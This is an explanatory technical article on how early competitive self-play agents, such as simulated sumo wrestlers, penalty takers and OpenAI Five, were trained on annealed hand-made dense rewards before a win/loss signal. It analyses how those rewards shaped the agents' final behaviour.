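# Annealed dense rewards in competitive self-play: how early agents were started on hand-made rewards, and what that did to their final behavior

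## Why did self-play agents need any reward besides winning?

Self-play trains a game-playing program against itself, using either its current version or a copy saved earlier in training as the opponent. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers have used self-play for Go, chess, poker and video games, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits it with strategies in these games that surpass human expertise.

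Several of the best-known early self-play systems started on rewards that their designers wrote by hand, although self-play is often said to need no reward except the result of the match. These systems included simulated sumo wrestlers and penalty takers from 2017, later simulated soccer teams, and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. The rewards were for things such as standing up, moving toward the ball, or collecting gold. Some designers later faded these rewards out, and others kept them or changed their weights. Designers added them largely because an agent that has never won a match can learn very little from a win/loss signal.

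### Policies, rewards and returns

OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a teaching text from 2018, describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. For a simulated wrestler, the observation is a long list of joint angles, speeds and contact forces, and the action sets how hard each joint pushes. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the systems discussed here it is a neural network that outputs probabilities, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Without that randomness the agent would be unlikely to find anything better than what it already does.

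The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a match, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return is

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The sumo and penalty-kick agents come from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who set $\gamma$ to 0.995. At that setting a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value.

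A discount factor is easier to picture as a stretch of time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI Five, defines the *horizon* as $H = T/(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is here the game time that one step takes, 0.133 seconds. One of its settings, a $\gamma$ of 0.9993, gives a horizon of about three minutes, while a game of Dota 2 lasts about 45. At the opening of such a game, a victory at the end counts for less than a millionth of its undiscounted value, so with that horizon the win alone can hardly influence the opening.

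Learning consists of adjusting the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* puts the basic rule simply: a high return pushes up the probabilities of the actions that led to it, and a low return pushes them down. High and low need a point of comparison, though, and the usual choice is what the policy achieves on average from the same situation. The difference between an action's result and that average is the action's *advantage*. Methods known as policy gradients then change the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

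$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The second factor is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. If the advantage is zero, the update doesn't push the action's probability up or down. Both the 2017 OpenAI system and OpenAI Five used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a version of this method that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

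A *sparse* reward arrives only at rare events, here mostly the win or loss at the end of a match. A *dense* reward arrives at most time steps, for example for staying upright. *Reward shaping* means adding hand-designed rewards to the true objective to make learning easier. One variant, potential-based shaping, gives reward only for changes in a score of the state, which leaves the best policies unchanged. *Annealing* means gradually changing a training setting on a schedule, here usually by lowering the weight of a dense reward.

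### An opponent of the right strength

Bansal and colleagues give two reasons to expect a lot from self-play. One is that a simple game can require complicated behavior, because most of the difficulty comes from the other player. Go, for example, has very simple rules, but winning takes extremely complex strategies. The other is that as the opponent improves, the agent's environment in effect becomes harder without anyone redesigning it.

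Designers also choose self-play because it gives an agent an opponent about as good as itself at every stage of training. Bansal and colleagues call this a "perfect curriculum". A beginner who plays only masters loses every game and learns little about which moves were less bad than others, while a strong player who plays only beginners can win with almost any moves. In practice, designers relax the matching a little. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

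Self-play appeals to designers because they do not have to specify good play. The 2017 agents learned to duck under a blocker's raised arms and to feint in front of a goalkeeper, though their rewards included no term for either.

### Ratings for a moving target

Self-play makes progress hard to measure because an agent playing its current self wins about half its games throughout training, however much it improves. Researchers therefore rate agents on matches against a wider set of opponents, using rating systems first used for chess players and online gamers.

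On the Elo scale only the gap between two ratings matters. If one player is $d$ points ahead, the usual formula for that player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A player with a 90-point lead wins about 63 percent of the time. A 150-point lead is a clear advantage, but it raises that only to about 70 percent.

TrueSkill works on the same principle but also tracks uncertainty, representing each player's skill as a bell curve that narrows as results come in. For Dota 2, Berner and colleagues fixed the scale so that an agent playing at random scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80 percent win rate. On the Elo scale, that win rate corresponds to a gap of roughly 240 points. A hand-scripted bot that could defeat beginners but not amateurs rated around 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rated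 254.

Equal gains on such a scale don't necessarily take equal effort. OpenAI Five quickly reached a rating of 200 early in training, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this is partly because bad agents are easier to beat consistently. Ratings also reduce skill to a single number. Zhang and colleagues point out that some games contain cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another. Two agents can then have similar ratings even if one usually beats the other.

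### The missing first win

An equal opponent guarantees a fair match. It does not guarantee that anybody wins.

In Go, even random play gives the learning rule a winner and a loser to learn from. Two players who place stones at random will still reach the end of the game, and the territory count will produce a winner. Draws are impossible under the usual scoring because the compensation for moving second includes a half point. Random chess games produce a winner less reliably, since they often end in draws, but some do end in checkmate.

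The simulated humanoid in the 2017 experiments has 17 powered joints, and sending them random commands does not make it walk. In one of the games, Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to opposite ends of the arena. The first to arrive gets +1000 and the other gets −1000. If neither arrives, both get −1000. Two humanoids that cannot walk will therefore each get −1000 in every match, even though they are evenly matched.

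Penalty kicks require even more of an agent. Bansal and colleagues note that the kicker can earn a positive reward only by reaching the ball and moving it past a defender and over the goal line. They call the chance of winning most such games by random actions "minuscule."

To see how this affects learning, suppose a kicker takes four penalties, and the training program computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the four from that attempt's reward.

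| Four attempts | Rewards | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miss, win/loss reward | −1000, −1000, −1000, −1000 | −1000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One goal, win/loss reward | +1000, −1000, −1000, −1000 | −500 | +1500, −500, −500, −500 |
| All miss, reward is minus the final distance to the ball in meters | −6, −5, −3, −2 | −4 | −2, −1, +1, +2 |

In the first row every advantage is zero. The kicker may have stumbled usefully toward the ball on one attempt and fallen backward on another, but the rewards are the same, so the update is zero. A single goal strongly reinforces whatever the kicker did on that attempt. The third row has no goals either, but the attempts that ended nearer the ball still become more likely. After enough of these updates, the kicker reaches the ball regularly and goals are no longer rare accidents.

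The defender also learns little from winning against a kicker that never reaches the ball, because it earns +1000 for almost anything it does inside its own area.

Researchers who train language models face the same problem. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to one question, and the training program calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if all the answers are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The usual charts of loss and accuracy can look stable while this happens.

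The zero does depend on the choice of comparison. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always counts +1 and a wrong one −1. A group of failures then pushes the model away from everything it just tried, which on average raises the chance that at least one answer in the next group succeeds. This helps when success is uncommon but within reach. It would do much less for a humanoid that cannot walk, because the failure of one random motion gives very little information about which other motion would work. The expected push is proportional to how much a small change in the policy would alter the chance of success, and when that chance is close to zero, small changes usually barely alter it.

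Real training runs are also noisier than the table. PPO usually compares results with a learned estimate of the expected return, and that estimate is poor early in training, so the first advantages are noise rather than exact zeros. Humanoid sumo is a partial exception to the argument. Bansal and colleagues observe that a humanoid with a random policy cannot stand and loses within a few steps, so a match between two of them presumably does have a winner, whichever topples second. Discounting also favors staying up longer, because a loss after 100 steps weighs only about 61 percent as much as an immediate one. But these signals reward falling slowly, which is very different from wrestling. Bansal and colleagues report that without a dense reward their agents were unable to explore the match reward.

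The need for extra reward depends as much on the agent's body as on the game. The other body in the sumo experiments was a four-legged "ant", and according to the paper, even a randomly moving ant is a good opponent in a small arena.

The problem also occurs in games without physics. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online war game on a grid, where a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. On a full-size map the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and a random policy rarely captures one. Their training program cuts off any game that reaches 2,048 turns and gives both sides 0, which matches the first row of the table except for the number. They kept the win/loss reward but made early games easier to win by starting training with the bases only two to six cells apart. So a beginner strictly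 needs only some way to reach a first win, and a dense reward is one way to provide it.

Long matches also make it hard to learn from the final result alone, even after an agent starts winning. A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150, while OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions per game. Working out which of those decisions deserve credit for the result is the *credit assignment problem*. Berner and colleagues state that their goal was to win, and that they added signals such as resources and kills to the reward because these made it easier to tell which actions had helped.

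### The dilemma of 2017

When Bansal and colleagues began, earlier researchers had already trained simulated bodies to stand and walk forward using dense rewards for speed and upright posture, given at every step. The same rewards would teach a simulated wrestler to stand.

That would not make the agent a good wrestler, and here Bansal and colleagues saw two obstacles. The practical one is that a dense reward for a contest is hard to write. For example, if the invented kicker above is rewarded only with minus its distance to the ball, its best policy is to walk up to the ball and stay there. A designer could add a term for the ball's distance to the goal, then another for getting past the defender, but each term would create new ways to earn a high reward without playing well.

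Even if somebody wrote such a reward successfully, Bansal and colleagues thought it would defeat the purpose of training by competition. The opponent was supposed to draw out skills the designer had not thought of, but a reward that spells out how to take a penalty trains the agent toward the designer's idea of a good one. Yet without some such help, the agents never become good enough to learn anything from competition, which Bansal and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg problem". Their solution was to reward basic movement only at the start and anneal that reward to zero, so that agents ended up training on the match result alone.

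## How did the sumo and penalty-kick agents move from a dense reward to win/loss?

Bansal and colleagues gave each agent two rewards and shifted the weight from the first to the second as training went on. The first, the *exploration reward*, was dense and mostly rewarded standing up and being in the right place. The second, the *competition reward*, came once, at the end of the match, and depended on the result. After the first 500 or 1,000 rounds of training, only the competition reward counted.

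### The contests and the bodies

Each of the four contests is a match between two agents in a physics simulator. In Run to Goal, the agents race to opposite ends of the arena. You Shall Not Pass uses the same arena, but only the runner has a goal to reach, and the blocker has to stop it. In Sumo, each agent tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout with a goal 6 units wide. The defender has to stay within 3 units of the goal, and leaving that area ends the match and gives the defender a 1,000-point penalty. In all four contests, an ordinary win earns +1000 and an ordinary loss −1000.

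The humanoid appears in all four contests, while the four-legged ant appears only in Run to Goal and Sumo. The ant has 8 powered joints, fewer than half as many as the humanoid. In the two contests with unequal roles, Bansal and colleagues trained a separate network for each role, so a kicker plays against a defender that is learning at the same time, or an earlier version of that defender, rather than a copy of itself.

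### The exploration rewards

The exploration rewards are adaptations of an existing reward for teaching a simulated body to walk. For the humanoid, the walking reward at each step is

$$r^h = v_{\text{fwd}} - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - 5\cdot 10^{-7}\,\lVert F\rVert^2 + C_{\text{alive}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{fwd}}$ is the forward speed. The vector $a$ holds the commands to the joints, so the second term penalizes effort. $F$ holds the contact forces, so the third penalizes hard impacts. $C_{\text{alive}}$ is a bonus for standing. In the original walking reward, a humanoid got +5 when its body was at the right height and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues changed this to +5 when the center of the body was at least 1 unit above the ground and −5 when it was lower. The ant gets +1 or −1, with a threshold of 0.28 units and larger penalties for effort and impact.

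Each contest then uses all or part of this walking reward and adds a term or two about position.

| Contest and role | Part of the walking reward | Added at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, and the runner in You Shall Not Pass | All of it | Minus the agent's distance to its goal |
| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | All except forward speed | Plus the runner's distance to its goal |
| Sumo | All except forward speed | Minus the agent's distance from the center of the ring |
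| Kicker | All of it | Minus the agent's distance to the ball, minus the ball's distance to the goal |
| Defender | All except forward speed, with a positive standing bonus only in front of the goal | Plus the ball's distance to the goal |

The dense sumo reward has no term for the opponent. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a 2017 post about the same experiments, the team took the walking reward, removed the speed term and subtracted the agent's distance from the center of the ring. A humanoid that stands still in the middle of the ring gets close to the maximum of 5 points a step, even with no opponent. If it falls over, it gets 10 points a step less, the same loss as being 10 units from the center. So the agent learns from this reward to stay on its feet and away from the edge. Both help in sumo, but it has to learn anything it does to its opponent from the match result.

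The penalty-kick rewards are closer to the actual task. The kicker earns more as the ball nears the goal, and the defender earns more when the ball stays away from it, but neither reward specifies how to shoot or make a save. Bansal and colleagues also did not tune the weights of the reward terms.

A companion paper from the same year, *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017), used a much more explicit sumo reward. It studied agents that keep learning between matches against a changing opponent. The robots, with four, six or eight legs, got dense rewards for moving toward the opponent and for hitting its torso, and a penalty that grew as the opponent got nearer the center. They could still use these rewards for learning at test time. If such a robot charges and shoves, competition may have had little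 to do with it, since the designers rewarded both behaviors directly. Direct rewards of this kind don't explain why the humanoid wrestlers of Bansal and colleagues learned to knock opponents over with their heads.

### The formula

At time step $t$ of a match, the agent's reward is

$$r_t = \alpha_t\,s_t + \mathbb{I}[t = T]\,(1-\alpha_t)\,R.$$

The exploration reward at step $t$ is $s_t$, and the competition reward is $R$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last step of the match, $T$, and 0 at all others, so $R$ enters the sum only once. The annealing factor $\alpha_t$ sets the balance between the two rewards. Although it has the subscript $t$, it falls over training iterations, so it is practically constant within one match.

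The factor $1-\alpha_t$ increases the weight on the competition reward as the exploration reward fades out, so an agent that happens to win early in training gets very little reward for the win.

Bansal and colleagues describe the factor as linear but don't state its starting value. The natural reading is 1. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, reused the formula for simulated animals whose limbs change shape during training, and they wrote the factor out as

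$$\kappa = \max\left(\frac{T_t - t}{T_t},\, 0\right),$$

where $t$ now counts rounds of training and $T_t$ is the round at which the dense reward disappears. This starts at 1, falls in a straight line and stays at 0 afterward.

In the 2017 experiments a round of training, or *iteration*, consisted of collecting 409,600 time steps of play and then updating the network on them. The factor reached zero after 500 iterations in three of the contests and after 1,000 in Kick and Defend. With a starting value of 1, the 500-iteration schedule looks like this for a sumo humanoid:

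| Iteration | Time steps so far | $\alpha$ | $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ | Standing bonus per step | Value of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 20.5 million | 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 100 |
| 250 | 102.4 million | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 500 |
| 450 | 184.3 million | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 900 |
| 495 | 202.8 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 990 |
| 500 and later | 204.8 million and more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

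The ratio in the fourth column compares the two weights, but it understates the exploration reward because an agent gets that reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.995, an endless stream of 5 points a step has a present value of $5/(1-0.995) = 1{,}000$ points, the same as an immediate win.

Suppose a humanoid stands in the center of the ring with 500 steps left, and it can either win at once or stand still until time runs out. The penalty for a draw is 1,000 points. Without the penalties for effort and impact, winning at once is worth $1000(1-\alpha)$, while standing still is worth about $918\alpha$ in bonuses, minus $82(1-\alpha)$ for the discounted draw penalty. Standing still is better while $\alpha$ is above 0.54, which covers roughly the first 230 iterations. During that period, almost half the schedule, an agent that maximized its reward perfectly could do better by delaying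 its win.

Real agents at that stage are far from perfect, and the exploration reward also loses influence for a reason the weights don't show. PPO learns from differences between results. Once a humanoid stands reliably, it gets the standing bonus almost whatever else it does, so the bonus largely cancels out between matches of similar length. The match result can then guide learning well before $\alpha$ reaches zero. But the agent can't easily learn to win *quickly* in that phase, because a quick win cuts off the bonuses. Bansal and colleagues also trained agents whose exploration reward never faded, and those agents lost to the annealed ones.

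Because the win/loss reward arrives so late, the training program's version of PPO estimated advantages from whole matches, whereas other versions used short stretches of play. This ensured that the data always included the final result.

### How long the fade lasted

The dense reward faded out over 204.8 million time steps in three of the contests and 409.6 million in Kick and Defend. Bansal and colleagues say this was about 10 to 15 percent of a typical run, which implies that runs with the 500-iteration schedule lasted roughly 3,300 to 5,000 iterations.

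Individual runs seem to have varied more than that. In one set of sumo experiments, the team compared agents up to about iteration 6,000, which would put the fade at 8 percent of training. The agents that OpenAI released apparently had shorter training. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training new opponents to exploit those agents, reports that the released agents were trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. If both teams counted steps the same way, the fade took up 15 to 30 percent of training for the released sumo agents and 30 to 60 percent for the penalty-kick agents. The sumo agents would still have trained mostly on match results alone, but that is less certain for the penalty-kick agents.

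The dense reward faded on a schedule that depended only on the iteration count, whether or not the agents had learned to walk. The formula had no switch to the match result, although Quartz's 2017 news report *When AI learns to sumo wrestle* describes one in the penalty-kick task after the agents had learned to walk. The team had to choose a suitable length for the fade in advance. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, call this manual fine-tuning and compute $\alpha$ from the agent's performance instead.

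Later users of the method chose very different lengths for the fade. Huang and colleagues ended it at 1,000 rounds. Their Run to Goal agents trained for at most 1,000 rounds and their sumo agents for at most 2,000, so the dense reward generally lasted for all or half of training. They also trained basic movement for about 100 rounds before the fade, partly because the eight-legged "spider" could otherwise learn to jump over its opponent and avoid the fight. Jumping over the opponent is a legal way to win a race, so the dense reward here both got the agents moving and steered them toward the kind of contest the designers had in mind.

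Instead of fading out the dense reward, designers can train agents in separate stages. Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025) do this for sumo in *HARL-A*, a set of simulated robot contests. A four-legged robot learns to walk to a target, then to push a block out of the ring, and only then faces an opponent, with a reward based purely on the result. Each stage starts from the network trained in the previous one. The reward for winning therefore never competes with a reward for standing around. But the designers have to choose the intermediate skills, and here they taught the robot to push, which is most of sumo and which the 2017 wrestlers had to discover on their own.

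### The hand-made parts that never faded

Once $\alpha$ reached zero, the agents trained only on $R$. Bansal and colleagues had written several of their own preferences into $R$ alongside the win/loss result, and these stayed at full strength until the end of training.

| Result | Rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo, one player wins | +1000 and −1000 | 0 |
| Sumo, draw | −1000 and −1000 | −2000 |
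| Runner stopped, blocker standing at the end | Blocker +1000, runner −1000 | 0 |
| Runner stopped, blocker on the ground | Blocker 0, runner −1000 | −1000 |
| Penalty saved without touching the ball, defender on the ground | Defender +1000, kicker −1000 | 0 |
| Penalty saved with a touch, defender standing at the end | Defender +2000, kicker −1000 | +1000 |

The defender can earn two 500-point bonuses, one for touching the ball and one for still standing when the match ends, but only if it prevents the goal. The stated reason for the bonuses is that they led to "more realistic looking defending behaviors."

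These bonuses can change which strategy is best. A defender that touches the ball and stays on its feet gets 2,000 points for a save, while one that touches the ball but ends up on the ground after diving gets 1,500. Both lose 1,000 points for each goal. A standing defender that saves half the penalties averages 500 points per penalty, and a diving defender has to save 60 percent to match that. If diving raised the save rate from 50 to 55 percent, the diver would be the better goalkeeper but would average fewer points.

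The blocker loses even more reward by falling. It gets +1000 if it stops the runner and stays upright, but 0 if it stops the runner and falls. Throwing itself in the runner's path is worthwhile only if that at least doubles its chance of success. A blocker that stays upright and succeeds 45 percent of the time gets the same average reward as one that falls and succeeds 90 percent of the time. So competition is a better explanation for the trained blockers' raised arms than for their standing.

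In sumo, the draw rule has the largest effect. A draw is penalized as much as a loss, so any attack with some chance of success beats waiting for a draw. Without that penalty, a wrestler who could safely hold out for a draw should attack only with a better than even chance of winning. The rule counteracts the habit of staying in the middle, which the exploration reward builds. Al-Shedivat and colleagues penalized draws less than losses, giving −1000 for a draw, −2000 for a loss and +2000 for a win, so an attack needed a 25 percent chance of winning to be worthwhile. Huang and colleagues copied those numbers for their own sumo contest, explaining that without the penalty, agents might not learn to be aggressive.

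The draw rule also means that sumo is not a zero-sum game, because one wrestler's gain does not always equal the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues call the contests zero-sum, which fits a clear win but not the original scoring of draws. Two wrestlers who would both rather take any risk than draw share an interest in a decisive result, though each still wants to win.

Gleave and colleagues note that, under the original rules, a sumo match is a tie if a player falls before its opponent has touched it. Two untrained humanoids that topple over on their own therefore both get −1000. So beginners in sumo, as in the other contests, lack a first win to learn from. Because a win requires contact, a trained wrestler also cannot win just by outlasting an unsteady opponent.

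### Older opponents and wider randomization

The reward schedule was one of several ways Bansal and colleagues made early training easier. They also trained each agent against randomly chosen earlier versions of its rival, because when agents always faced the latest version, one of the two often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered.

Four sumo agents were trained with different limits on how old their opponents could be, then played against each other. The humanoid did best with opponents from the more recent half of its history, winning 63 percent of its matches on average, compared with 25 percent for the humanoid trained only against the latest version. The ant did best with opponents from its whole history, winning 50 percent, compared with 34 percent for the ant trained only against the latest version. The difference may come from the very early opponents, since an untrained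 ant can resist its opponent but an untrained humanoid can't.

The choice of which past versions to play against also determines how long versions trained on the dense reward remain as opponents. An agent at iteration 5,000 that draws evenly from its whole history still plays about one match in ten against a version from the first 500 iterations. If it draws only from the more recent half, the last of those early versions leaves the pool at iteration 1,000.

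Bansal and colleagues also helped the agents by varying the starting conditions only slightly at first and widening the variation during training. In Kick and Defend, agents that faced widely varying ball and player positions from the beginning never learned to kick. Agents that always started from the same positions learned to kick the ball only from that one position. Bansal and colleagues report that gradually widening the variation worked well in all the contests. In its first iterations, a kicker therefore got points just for approaching the ball, which was always in nearly the same place.

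## What happened when the dense reward was never removed?

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of fading out the exploration reward by training a second set of agents that received the full exploration reward plus the full competition reward throughout. When the two sets played each other, the agents whose exploration reward had faded to zero won.

Annealed agents played constant-reward agents in sumo, with both bodies, and in Kick and Defend, with the annealed agent as kicker in some games and defender in others. The team estimated win rates at intervals during training, using 800 games for each estimate, which keeps the standard error below 2 percentage points. The paper plots the win rates as curves, but its text gives no percentages and reports only that the annealed agents won "by a margin." The constant-reward agents also needed more training data to learn, even though they had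 a dense reward throughout.

### How the constant-reward agents played

In sumo, the agents that kept the dense reward throughout training learned to stand and to move toward the center of the ring. In the penalty-kick game, the defender trained this way learned to stay on its feet but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, and a defender trained with an annealed reward easily stopped it.

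The kicker's habit follows from the distance terms in its exploration reward, which subtract the kicker's distance to the ball and the ball's distance to the goal. If the ball lies on a straight line between the kicker and the goal, those two distances add up to the kicker's own distance to the goal. For example, if the kicker is 8 units from the goal and the ball is 1 unit ahead of it, the distances are 1 and 7. If it kicks the ball 5 units forward, they become 6 and 2, and the penalty is still 8. A shot angled away from the defender is penalized slightly more, because the ball ends up farther from the kicker. So these terms reward the kicker for approaching the goal and give it nothing extra for shooting.

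The defender's case is less obvious, because the annealed defender also had a permanent reward for standing, yet it learned to block the ball with its arms and legs. But the annealed defender got its 500-point bonus for ending upright only if it prevented a goal, while the constant-reward defender got 5 points at every step for standing in front of the goal, whatever happened to the ball.

### Why standing still paid in sumo

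Bansal and colleagues don't put numbers on the sumo failure, but a rough calculation from their settings goes a long way toward explaining it. Suppose a match lasts at most 500 steps, which is the limit they give for a separate balance test. Suppose also that a humanoid stands near the center, and ignore the small penalties for effort and impact. With the discount factor of 0.995, the possible outcomes are worth roughly this much at the start of the match:

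| Outcome | Standing bonuses | Match result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at step 100 | 394 | +606 | 1,000 |
| Win at the last step | 918 | +82 | 1,000 |
| Draw at the last step | 918 | −82 | 836 |
| Loss at step 100 | 394 | −606 | −212 |

Winning at step 100 instead of at the end raises the value of the win by 524 points, but the agent gives up 524 points of standing bonuses, so it has no incentive to win sooner.

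The agent still has a reason to win. A certain victory is worth 1,000 and a draw without fighting only 836, so the bonus alone would not stop a perfect wrestler from attacking a helpless opponent. But attacks can fail, and a failed attack loses a lot of reward. A fight at step 100 with even odds is worth 394 on average, less than half as much as standing still until time runs out.

More generally, suppose there are $n$ steps left and the agent can either attack now, winning with probability $p$ and otherwise losing, or stand still and draw. Counting from the current step, the attack is worth $2000p - 1000$. Waiting is worth $1000(1-\gamma^n)$ in bonuses minus $1000\gamma^n$ for the draw. Attacking is better when

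$$p > 1-\gamma^n.$$

With the competition reward alone, the same calculation gives a threshold exactly half as high.

| Steps left | Chance of winning needed, both rewards | Chance needed, competition reward only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92% | 46% |
| 250 | 71% | 36% |
| 100 | 39% | 20% |

A draw and a loss carry the same penalty, but the right-hand column isn't zero because discounting shrinks a penalty that is still hundreds of steps away.

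The permanent bonus lets both wrestlers do well by not fighting. Two constant-reward humanoids that leave each other alone get 836 each, or 1,672 combined, compared with only 788 combined if one of them wins at step 100. With the competition reward alone, a draw is worse for the pair than a decisive match. The wrestlers still have one small reason for contact, since they can't both occupy the exact center and each loses a point per step for every unit away from it.

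This calculation doesn't explain why the constant-reward agents lost. They were penalized more for falling than the annealed agents were. Losing at step 100 instead of drawing reduced their reward by 1,048 points, compared with 524 under the competition reward alone, so they should have been good at resisting attacks. The most likely explanation is that they met few attacks in training because their opponents were also standing still. If so, the permanent reward did much of its harm by making the opponents worse. Training a constant-reward agent against annealed opponents would have tested this, but the paper includes no such run.

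The calculation also works less well for the ant, whose standing bonus is only 1 point a step. A constant-reward ant gets about 685 points for a win at step 100, 266 for a win at the end and 102 for a draw, so it has a strong incentive to win early. Attacking at the start of the match is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least about 55 percent, not far above the 46 percent needed without the bonus. Yet Bansal and colleagues report that the annealed agents won in ant sumo too. The ant's effort penalty may be part of the reason, since it is five times as heavy as the humanoid's, and commands of 0.5 to all eight joints cancel the standing bonus.

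### A test of one mixture

The constant-reward agents all trained on the same mixture, with both rewards at full weight. The two rewards were in the same ratio as at the halfway point of the annealing schedule, but each was twice as large. The experiment therefore shows that this dense reward did harm when it stayed on, but not that a designer has to remove a dense reward completely.

A much smaller permanent reward might have done no damage. If the standing bonus had stayed at 0.05 points a step, about its level at iteration 495 of the sumo schedule, a humanoid would need a 46 percent chance of winning to justify attacking at the start of the match, practically the same as with no bonus. Since the reward weights were untuned, a better-chosen constant mixture could have been a much stronger competitor. The comparison also did not control for the overall size of the rewards. Doubling every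 reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change how training goes, because the network that estimates returns has to fit larger numbers.

Results also depend on luck in the training run, which averaging over 800 games can't remove. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind each curve, and it reports that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behavior. Agents also specialized against the opponents they trained with and did worse against agents from other runs. To counter this, the team trained three sumo policies together, each playing against all three, and compared the best of them with the best of three policies trained separately. The jointly trained humanoid did significantly better, while the two methods performed about equally well for the ant. Changing the training opponents was therefore enough to produce a clear gap between humanoids, even with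 the same reward.

### Did competition teach the skills?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the learned behaviors are "mostly a result of the natural curriculum" of competition, not of the exploration reward. Their simplest argument is that the exploration reward has no term for most of these behaviors. This is convincing for specific tricks, such as the sumo humanoids' head butts.

Both sets of agents trained by self-play and received the competition reward, so the ablation shows only that competition was not enough to produce good wrestling while a large standing bonus remained. But every agent in the comparison had started on the exploration reward. The result therefore can't show how much of the annealed agents' final style, such as their stable fighting stance, came from those first 500 iterations. Measuring that would require a comparison with agents that had learned to fight without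 the exploration reward. The paper includes no curve to support its claim that agents trained without this reward fail.

Later work on fighting humanoids supports the need for some kind of head start. In *RoboStriker* (2026), a paper on humanoid boxing, a version that went straight into self-play without a warm-up phase had a hit rate of 0.050, compared with 0.685 for the full system. The paper attributes this to the sparse reward. A head start can also come from something other than a reward. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained a controller on about two hours of recorded human combat moves. A second network then learned to choose among those moves in self-play, with rewards only for hits and knockouts, and the fighters learned coordinated strikes and evasions. Matches also ended early if the fighters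 stayed far apart, which discourages a standoff without rewarding them for approaching. Because the style of movement comes from the human recordings, the experiment can't show what competition would have produced by itself. In games where agents don't have to balance a body, win/loss training can work without such preparation, as it did for Straka and colleagues.

Bansal and colleagues also tested balance by putting a sumo-trained humanoid in simulated gusts of wind, with no opponent, and comparing it with a humanoid that had only learned to walk. The gusts came every 50 steps, starting at step 50, and each trial lasted at most 500 steps.

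| Force of the gusts | Average steps before falling, sumo agent | Average steps before falling, walking agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The sumo agent clearly balanced better, although the gap shrank as the gusts got stronger. OpenAI's post describes the walking agents as falling over "immediately," which is an exaggeration for the weaker gusts. Competition is a plausible cause of the difference, because the sumo agent trained against an opponent that pushed it. But the two agents' dense rewards also differed, and only the sumo agent's penalized being down. A humanoid trained only on the sumo exploration reward would have been a better comparison.

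### Opponents that win by lying down

The annealed agents beat the constant-reward agents, but they weren't hard to beat in general. Gleave and colleagues froze the agents OpenAI had released and trained a new opponent, or *adversary*, against each one. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent as many as the frozen agents had.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker and won 86 percent of its matches, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker. It never stood up. It lay on the floor in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed starting position, the runner won 99 percent of its matches against the same adversary, but the normal blocker's win rate rose to 78 percent. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner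 observed, not by blocking well.

In sumo, where a humanoid loses immediately if it lies down, the adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One of the three released wrestlers kept falling over while trying to tackle it and lost 88 percent of the time. Against the other two, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of the time, less than the best ordinary opponents did. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which compares later attacks in the same contests, also describes sumo adversaries that kneel. The kneeling adversary was about as passive as the constant-reward agents, so passivity alone can't be why those agents lost.

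Some released agents also struggled against much simpler opponents. In Kick and Defend, goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won as often as 30 to 50 percent of the time. In sumo and You Shall Not Pass, such opponents won less than 1 percent of the time.

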